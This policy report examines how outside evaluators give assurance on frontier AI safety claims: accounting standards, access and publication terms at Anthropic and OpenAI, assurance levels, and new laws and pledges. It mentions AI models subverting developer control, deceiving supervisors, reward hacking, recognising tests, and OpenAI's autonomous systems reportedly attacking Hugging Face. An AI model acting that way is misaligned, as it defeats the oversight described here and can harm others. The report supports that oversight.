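# Assurance for AI Safety Evaluations: Independence, Replicability and the Accountability of Evaluators

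## What is an assurance scheme, and what would it add to AI safety testing?

Assurance is the justified confidence that an independent check gives people in a claim they cannot check themselves. Investors rely on it when they read a company's accounts, and so do parents when they buy a car seat with a safety mark. An assurance scheme is a set of standing rules for what standard a claim must meet, how to test it, who may test it, what the report must contain and which sanctions follow when a tester gets it wrong.

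Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make many claims that outsiders cannot check. A developer may say that its model will not guide a novice through making a pathogen, that nobody can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or that its safeguards stop criminals from using the model to break into computer networks. The developer's staff test these claims, and a few outside organisations, known as evaluators, also test some of them.

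Few standing rules govern outside evaluations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. Those with more access usually got it through one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they depended on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. The developer therefore mostly chooses the test and the tester, and has a large say in what others get to read.

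This doesn't make the results wrong. Brundage and colleagues credit government testers in Britain and the United States with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But a reader of a good published result can't tell whether the test was hard or whether worse results went unpublished. Some developers now concede the point. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a newsletter piece from a group that promotes outside checks on AI, quotes a 2026 policy framework from the developer Anthropic as stating that "self-assessment is not enough".

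### Three parties and a yardstick

Accountants have detailed rules for this sort of checking. Their general standard for claims other than past financial results is ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues. National bodies reprint it, including the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (*ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, 2022). An engagement under the standard has three parties: the responsible party answers for the thing under examination, the practitioner gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion, and the intended users rely on that conclusion. The intended users must include someone other than the responsible party.

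Suppose a developer claims that its model's safeguards block help with serious cyberattacks. The developer is the responsible party and an outside evaluator is the practitioner. The users might be a regulator, a bank that wants to use the model on its own code, an insurer, or the public. If the evaluator works only for the developer's benefit, accountants would call the work consulting rather than assurance, though it may well be valuable.

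The evaluator also needs criteria for judging the claim. ISAE 3000 requires these criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to users. The choice of criteria can decide the result. In the standard's own example, one assessor might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. Similarly, one evaluator could test the cyber claim by sending the model a fixed list of a thousand harmful requests and counting the refusals, while another could pay skilled hackers to spend two weeks trying to persuade it to comply. A model that refused all thousand requests could still give way to the hackers.

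Two further rules in ISAE 3000 are directly relevant to AI. The practitioner, not the client, decides which procedures to carry out and how far to take them. If the client limits the scope so much that the practitioner expects to be unable to reach a conclusion, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

Accountants also offer a more limited service, the agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the client and the practitioner agree on the steps in advance. The practitioner reports the findings from each step but gives no overall conclusion. Much current AI testing looks closer to this than to assurance. An evaluator gets a few weeks with a model, runs the tests it can, and reports the scores, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions.

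### Who checks, and what they issue

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard that defines terms for product testing, sorts checks by who performs them. A first-party check is done by the provider, as when a developer's in-house team attacks its own model. A second-party check is done by someone with an interest in using the product, such as a bank that tests a model before buying it. Product-safety regulators also count as second parties because they act for users. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

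ISO/IEC counts even an external body's work as first-party if the provider controls that body and it works on the provider's behalf. Its example is a consultant who carries out internal audits. The definition doesn't specify how much control is too much, which is awkward for AI because developers can have so much influence over the timing and scope of a test. ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from someone else's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. An evaluator can be formally independent but less than impartial because it wants another contract from the developer.

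The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, points out that first-party checks can be thorough because insiders have privileged access, and that they leave a paper trail for later scrutiny (CDT, 2025). Checks by outsiders are usually somewhat less thorough but more credible.

Four more terms describe what the checker does or issues. An evaluation is a test or structured investigation of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work, and it may produce only a number. An audit is a systematic check of claims, systems or practices against criteria set in advance, and it ends in a reported conclusion. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is a recognised body's finding that an evaluator or certifier is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. A model might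 one day be certified, while the laboratory that tested it would be accredited.

People in the field use "audit" and "assurance" inconsistently. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) treats an audit as the type of assurance that deals with financial statements and other past financial information. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes audits as punitive and focused on outcomes, mostly after release, whereas assurance also covers how people built the system and aims to improve it. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for an assessment of the whole company, including its processes. When a law or press release mentions an "AI audit", it therefore helps to ask which criteria the auditor used.

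### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance, which an audit of a company's accounts provides, is high but not absolute. Limited assurance is substantially lower. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from Kenya's accountancy institute, describes the wording of the conclusion as positive for reasonable assurance and negative for limited. In a positive conclusion on the cyber claim, accountants would say roughly that, in their opinion, the safeguards meet the stated criteria in all material respects. In a negative one, they would say that they came across nothing to make them think the developer's statement is materially wrong. The negative conclusion is much weaker, because someone who checked very little can truthfully report having come across nothing, but it sounds nearly as strong to a layperson.

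Limited and reasonable assurance also require different work. For limited assurance, ISAE 3000 allows the practitioner to rely on questioning staff and checking whether trends look plausible, and to examine fewer items. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner has to assess where misstatements are likely, understand the client's internal controls, and confirm that the relevant controls exist by doing more than asking the people in charge of them. A limited assurance engagement on the cyber claim might consist of reading the developer's test reports, interviewing the safety team and re-running a sample of attacks. A reasonable assurance engagement would probably add new attacks designed by the evaluator, and proof that customers get the same filters as the tested version.

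Limited assurance ranges from barely meaningful to just short of reasonable assurance, so the practitioner's report has to summarise the procedures. ISAE 3000 recognises that only reasonable assurance may be meaningful where a wrong conclusion would harm users badly enough, and serious cyberattacks seem to be such a case. Still, limited assurance has been the starting point for sustainability reporting, another new subject. The IAASB notes that most jurisdictions now moving to mandatory assurance of sustainability reports begin with limited assurance and plan to move to a higher level over time. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale for AI, the AI Assurance Levels, and also call its lowest level limited assurance.

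Even reasonable assurance leaves some risk of error, because practitioners test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Accountants call the chance that their procedures miss a real problem "detection risk", and it is the only part of the overall risk that the practitioner directly influences. It is probably harder to reduce for AI safeguards than for accounts, because a ledger has a finite number of entries, while there is no practical limit to the ways of phrasing a request to a model. Evaluators who find no way past the safeguards have shown only that they didn't find one in the time they had.

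### The chain of trust in product testing

Most readers can't judge evaluators any better than they can judge models. Product testing addresses this with several layers of checks. A laboratory tests the product, a certifier decides whether the product meets the standard, an accreditor checks the laboratory and the certifier, and accreditors check one another. Laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, product certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17065, and accreditors follow ISO/IEC 17011. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released* describes how the American standards institute's accreditation arm accredits against the first two. Frontier AI safeguards have no complete chain of this kind, but it is easy to imagine one for the cyber claim.

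Before any testing, the owner of an assurance scheme writes down which attacks count as serious, how much help is too much, how hard the testers must try, and what failure rate is acceptable. Without these requirements, a laboratory can report that 2% of attempts got through, but nobody can say whether that is a pass. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), technical standards for AI are still in development, so it is unclear what requirements AI systems, or the firms assuring them, should have to meet.

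The laboratory then attacks the model and records what it did, which version it tested and which filters were on. The laboratory standard, ISO/IEC (2017), covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation. Without the laboratory, the certifier would have only the developer's own figures.

The certifier reviews the results alongside any other evidence and decides whether to certify the system. Its statement has a defined scope, and much of the difficulty with AI concerns that scope. Brundage and colleagues describe two ways in which a sound finding can mislead. The first is "configuration drift", where the developer relaxes a filter, adds a tool or swaps a safety classifier, and customers are no longer using the system the laboratory tested. The second is "portfolio blindness", where the flagship product passes but nobody examines a preview build for business partners or an internal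 version with wider permissions. In principle, a certifier can deal with both by naming the exact versions the certificate covers, repeating the checks at intervals (known as surveillance), and suspending or withdrawing the certificate when the system no longer meets the requirement. If there is a laboratory but no certifier, an out-of-date test report stays in circulation, and nobody is responsible for withdrawing it.

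Anyone can set up as a certifier, though, so an accreditor checks whether certifiers are any good. UKAS's *Quality Policy* (2026), from Britain's national accreditation body, describes this as assessing competence, impartiality, integrity and reliability "for clearly defined scopes of work". The scope matters because competence in testing toy safety is no evidence that a laboratory can test for hacking risks. DBT's *Conformity assessment and accreditation*, guidance from Britain's Department for Business and Trade, records certifiers' concern about the growing number of organisations that sell certification without UKAS accreditation. Unaccredited certifiers could also multiply in a market for quick AI safety certificates.

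Accreditors evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, and those in the arrangement recognise one another's work. Since 1 January 2026 a single body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), has run this system worldwide, replacing two older bodies. UKAS describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Without this system, an evaluator with a British accreditation might have to seek accreditation again in France and Japan, or a developer could look for the country with the laxest accreditor.

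The chain of accreditation and certification passes trust along, but it can't fix a bad test. If the scheme calls for only weak attacks, an accredited certifier will issue a properly scoped certificate based on them. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, warns that a poorly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change much about how employers behave. The UK government worried that certifying assurance methods while best practice is still forming may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. It judged the AI assurance market too immature, for now, to get the full benefit of either process certification or accreditation. That is a fair reason to go slowly with certificates, but a much weaker reason to let developers keep choosing the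 test and the tester in the meantime.

### What a scheme for AI would have to settle

Replicability means that if one evaluator reports that a model's cyber safeguards hold, another team with its own setup should be able to reach the same finding. This is hard to achieve. According to Fathom, OpenAI's May 2026 playbook on outside evaluations emphasises that what a model can do depends on the system around it, so two competent teams can test the same model and get different results.

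The evaluator also needs access to the real system, including material the developer has good reasons to keep secret. It needs independence, which is difficult when the developer hires it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* treats that conflict of interest as serious enough to justify compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers have their own money at risk if the assessment is wrong. The evaluator also needs someone else to confirm its competence. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, few organisations in the field can do rigorous and secure work.

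A certificate doesn't settle who is liable if an evaluator declares safeguards sound and an attacker later gets through them. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee, so liability has to come from contracts, statutes or the courts.

The remaining requirement concerns a developer's promise to spend a certain share of its budget on safety. An accountant could check this claim like any other, given suitable criteria. Those criteria would have to specify whether the salaries of the team that builds the cyber filters count as safety spending, and how much of the computing power that the team shares with others counts.

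## What are outside evaluators of frontier AI allowed to see and publish?

Until 2026, an evaluator that tested a developer's unreleased model often needed the developer's approval before publishing anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is unusually open about such terms and includes excerpts from the contracts. Evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Under the excerpted terms, the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's work product and the terms of the agreement were all confidential. An evaluator that found a serious flaw in an unreleased model therefore needed written consent to describe it, and apparently also to disclose the terms of its agreement.

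OpenAI gave evaluators better access than ordinary users get, including early versions of its models, some of them without the usual safeguards. It let several groups read the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. It offered to pay all the evaluators, and never made payment depend on the result. In one case, OpenAI tested whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, to help with biological or cyber attacks. It asked outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the test, which few organisations outside the big developers could have run. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to the reviewers' comments and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

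This kind of access is still mostly limited to a model. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such access misses much of the danger. A model may do harm inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Someone who receives the finished model a few weeks before launch can do little about the first two problems, however good the tests are. Three arrangements in 2026 aimed to give evaluators more access inside the company.

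### METR's pilot with four developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran the first of these between 16 February and 16 March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concerns whether the AI agents that these companies use internally could start operating without human knowledge or permission.

Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and answered questions about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

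METR openly states that it agreed to let any company withdraw silently, for any reason, until the company had approved the use of its non-public information. All four named companies stayed, but outsiders cannot tell whether another withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some supporting details were removed without a note.

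METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and it acknowledges that this affected its judgement calls in editing. It admits that it sometimes left out a criticism of a company when it couldn't firmly support the point and the point had little bearing on its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

This can be fairly defended, since an evaluator should drop claims it can't support, and METR stands by its conclusions. But a reader could reasonably want to know which of the four companies has the weakest monitoring, and METR had a reason unrelated to the evidence to avoid answering. Few evaluators disclose anything like this, so METR's candour shouldn't make it look worse than evaluators that disclose less.

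### Anthropic lets METR in

In September 2026 Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and the next month it began giving six METR staff what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likens them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. They get company hardware, a place to work, and access to internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories.

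Anthropic says it withholds some material because malicious actors could use it, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Its other evaluators, who include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access to models and free tokens (the units in which developers meter a model's use) to run them.

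The older terms were much weaker, as a METR review published five days after the announcement shows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR had far deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative.

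The older terms were not necessarily better, since evaluators who see little have little to redact. Deeper access shifts the argument from what evaluators may see to what they may publish, so the predefined categories matter a great deal. METR describes Anthropic's right to redact in that assessment as covering any non-public information, which sounds much broader than the announcement described. METR was at least allowed to disclose that Anthropic had used the right, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

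Evaluators with access also need to know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the promise followed revelations that OpenAI's own autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, under one of these principles, developers should have time to fix problems before the findings are published.

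On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation will place staff inside the company to work on an agreed subject. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research has the broadest remit of the four. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them. The team will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. They get selected unreleased models, training data, evaluation results and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

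METR will do a narrower but deeper review of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, under which METR sets its own priorities within that run and looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests missed. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

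Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what was intended). Its terms are the clearest of the four. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted findings.

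Transluce may test at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but it may not publish results about any such model. If it found that an internal model deceived its supervisors more often than the released ones do, the board committee would learn of it, but not the public. The case for embedding people rests largely on risks that arise before release, so this restriction removes much of the benefit to outsiders.

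The fourth organisation, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. By the accountants' test, it is closer to consulting than assurance.

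| Engagement | Scope | Access | Payment | Redaction | Delay | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Six staff, close to Anthropic's own risk team | None, but free model access and tokens | Predefined categories, by Anthropic's account | Assessment of October came out on 5 November | METR's own reports; no veto |
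| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, data and records | OpenAI's general policy is to offer it | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask for one | Two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | None | Confidential information | OpenAI may ask for one | METR's own findings |
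| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may ask for one | Own report, on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Embedded interpretability researchers | OpenAI's general policy is to offer it | Confidential information | OpenAI may ask for one | Findings as the work proceeds |

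The biggest improvement over OpenAI's terms of a year earlier is probably the right to discuss the terms themselves. Apollo Research and Transluce can both explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions limited their work. Apollo Research calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential. They don't supply the missing evidence, but they keep a heavily restricted assessment from being mistaken for a thorough one.

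OpenAI's critics instead compare the agreements with Altman's promise, and on that comparison they have a strong case. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Anthropic had no standards to follow either, yet it gave METR much more access. OpenAI's reply is still reasonable for a pilot, and Transluce already plans a fuller assessment with the company in early 2027.

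### Talking to staff

An evaluator can learn from documents what a company meant to do, but employees often know what it actually did and which awkward questions nobody has thought to ask.

At OpenAI, Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees the company has approved in advance. If any other employee contacts the assessors, NPR reports, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people. As Von Arx reads it, only two of the four organisations may talk to employees at all.

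Publishing what employees say is harder still. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish an OpenAI employee's statement unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in September, for example, Apollo Research might be able to establish this from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

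The rule has some merit, because employees misremember things and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. A good evaluator would look for the logs anyway. But some of the most important things that staff know leave no record, such as whether managers dismissed a warning, and for those the rule leaves the decision to the company under examination. Requiring advance approval makes this worse, because an employee with a complaint has to raise it in a setting that the employer knows about.

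A recent dispute at OpenAI is a concrete example of this worry. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

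Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a rule on sensitive information during a conversation that the company wanted to take place. Even then, people whose work involved talking to METR either didn't know what they were allowed to share or didn't accept the limits. Whatever the company intended, their former colleagues now have good reason to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. A written list of what staff may share, with protection for anyone who goes beyond it in good faith, would help more than another assurance that OpenAI welcomes outside scrutiny.

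### The security risks of access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. An evaluator that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves, and is usually smaller and poorer than the developer. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has drawn up a matrix that maps kinds of access to their risks. It is meant to match precautions to access, so that someone who only sends questions to a model doesn't face the same controls as someone who has access to its weights.

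METR's experience suggests that attackers are interested in evaluators. Its August 2026 security update describes two incidents from that year (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available models at METR's expense. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. They failed, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either incident. It treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

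METR describes elaborate precautions to protect confidential information. Every unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see what it writes. New staff practise keeping information confidential under mock questioning. Staff must also be careful when naming calendar events, because the names appear on screens outside meeting rooms.

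Confidentiality practices also limit what the public hears. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, and warns them that confirming a lack of access reveals information by exclusion. This is sensible for an organization that holds others' confidential information, but if a developer denies METR access to an important model, METR's staff may feel unable to mention it.

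Working on the developer's premises solves part of the problem. OpenAI supplies Transluce with devices and infrastructure, and Anthropic does something similar for METR, so the most sensitive material need not leave the premises. But the evaluator then works on machines the developer controls. A developer could in principle see which files its evaluators open and guess what they suspect. An agreement barring the company from looking at those records would place little burden on it.

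### How much assurance does this access support?

Readers can't judge how far to believe a result from the evaluator's access alone. To address this, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. The four levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company.

AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a short, fixed period. The auditor sees some non-public information but accepts much of it as the company presents it. The conclusion is useful if the company is broadly honest, but it gives only limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues judged that the best practice at the time was at about this level, and recommended AAL-1 as a general baseline for frontier developers.

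At AAL-2 the audit takes longer and covers the organisation as well as its models. Auditors compare the company's account with internal documents and with what its staff tell them, so careless or flattering claims are much less likely to go unnoticed, though an organised effort to mislead the auditors might still succeed. Brundage and colleagues set AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

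AAL-3 calls for lasting access, and for evidence that the auditor can gather or confirm without relying on the company's word for anything important. Conclusions at this level should hold up even if some people at the company have been hiding things. AAL-4 audits are continuous, and their methods have to work even if the company is actively trying to deceive its auditors. That level of confidence would matter for an agreement between rival states, since neither would accept the other's word, but nobody yet knows how to provide it for frontier AI.

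Another proposal deals only with access. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says that outside evaluators should have appropriate access but does not define it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and colleagues (2026) suggest defining it with three levels. At the first, evaluators can only query the model and are given little other information about it. The second gives them a partial view of the model's workings and substantial information. The third gives them access to the model's internals and comprehensive information. The paper sensibly treats the length of access separately, since full access for three days may be less useful than partial access for three months.

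Extensive access to a model doesn't always lead to much assurance for the public. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which puts them near the top of the scale for access, but their work supports little assurance because they aren't there to reach a conclusion on the public's behalf.

METR's spring pilot is AAL-1 work. It covered whole companies, as a higher level would require, but it lasted a month and relied heavily on what those companies chose to supply. Transluce's six-week engagement at OpenAI is also AAL-1. Apollo Research's engagement is closer to AAL-2, with four months and access to a good range of internal records, but Apollo can't speak freely with staff. METR's engagement at Anthropic is the closest in the industry to AAL-2. Whether it reaches that level will depend on how much of the company METR examines and whether anyone writes down the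 criteria Anthropic is supposed to meet. Without written criteria, none of these engagements is strictly an audit.

To reach AAL-2, OpenAI could let assessors read internal messages, talk to any employee in confidence, and publish what they find about internal models, after a delay if necessary. Both companies could also promise to explain publicly why they ended any engagement early.

Reaching AAL-3 is a much bigger step. Apollo Research will work from records that OpenAI selects, and would have trouble noticing if one were missing. To rule out such omissions, an evaluator would need to collect logs directly from the systems that produce them, on a schedule the company doesn't control.

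## Which laws and pledges now call for independent AI evaluation?

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators in voluntarily and could stop doing so. Illinois has passed the first US law requiring frontier developers to hire outside auditors, but the audits don't begin until 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. In Europe, a voluntary code calls for developers to get external evaluations, with exceptions. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives would require much more than these measures, but Congress hasn't passed it.

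### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

The accord has four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes almost in full. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and makes sure the models don't break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator"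 separately assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers.

The outside auditor's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company sets its software to review one in every thousand actions that its AI agents take, and the software does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended. The accord doesn't clearly require the auditor to judge whether one in a thousand is enough.

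The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" convene the board committee to review compliance.

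The order is odd because the auditor starts a month before the company must have any standards to audit against. An early start could help if the auditor points out gaps in the drafts, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be checking its own work.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Stan notes that it also sets no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the report in 2029 and still have technically kept its promise. Under the four layers, that report goes to the company's own board committee, so outsiders get no assurance unless the company chooses to publish it.

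The accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. A company that lied about hiring an auditor might still break American laws against deceptive business practices, but one that commissioned a weak audit and described it accurately probably wouldn't.

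The first deadline may change very little for Anthropic and OpenAI, because the phrase "auditor or evaluator" looks broad enough to cover METR and the other organisations they already work with. The accord matters more for any signatory without such an arrangement.

### The Illinois law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits it requires begin a year later. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later modifications. Only "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, must be audited. Freeman Mathis & Gary's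 *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* notes that the law covers developers that carry out only part of their activity in Illinois, so a company isn't exempt just because it is based in California.

The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of earlier laws in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. It must also publish a report before it releases a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Illinois adds an annual audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the first such requirement in the United States. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase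 of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as part of a wider shift from disclosure by developers to verification by outsiders.

The law also has rules on access, record-keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. These rules are a clear improvement on the accord, which lets a company settle all of this privately with its auditor.

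The bigger weakness is that developers set the standard they are audited against. As Freeman Mathis & Gary describe it, the auditor verifies that the developer complies with its own safety framework. Imagine that one developer promises to "test for cyber risks before release", while another promises two weeks of attacks by expert hackers and a second round after every major update. The first passes after a short test, while the second fails because it skipped one of its six rounds, although it did far more testing. Developers' lawyers will therefore advise them to promise less.

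Publishing the framework limits the damage, since customers, journalists and regulators can see how little a company has promised. The law also requires every framework to address certain subjects, including cybersecurity and internal use, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. An audit that finds full compliance with a weak framework may make that framework look stronger than it is.

### The EU Code of Practice

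The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign it have to show compliance by other means. Meta, which signed the White House accord, refused to sign the Code in 2025.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires a developer to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. The accord lists no such requirements for evaluators.

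The Code lets a developer go without external evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. It also allows this if the developer has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed. A developer that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also justify the absence of external evaluators to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

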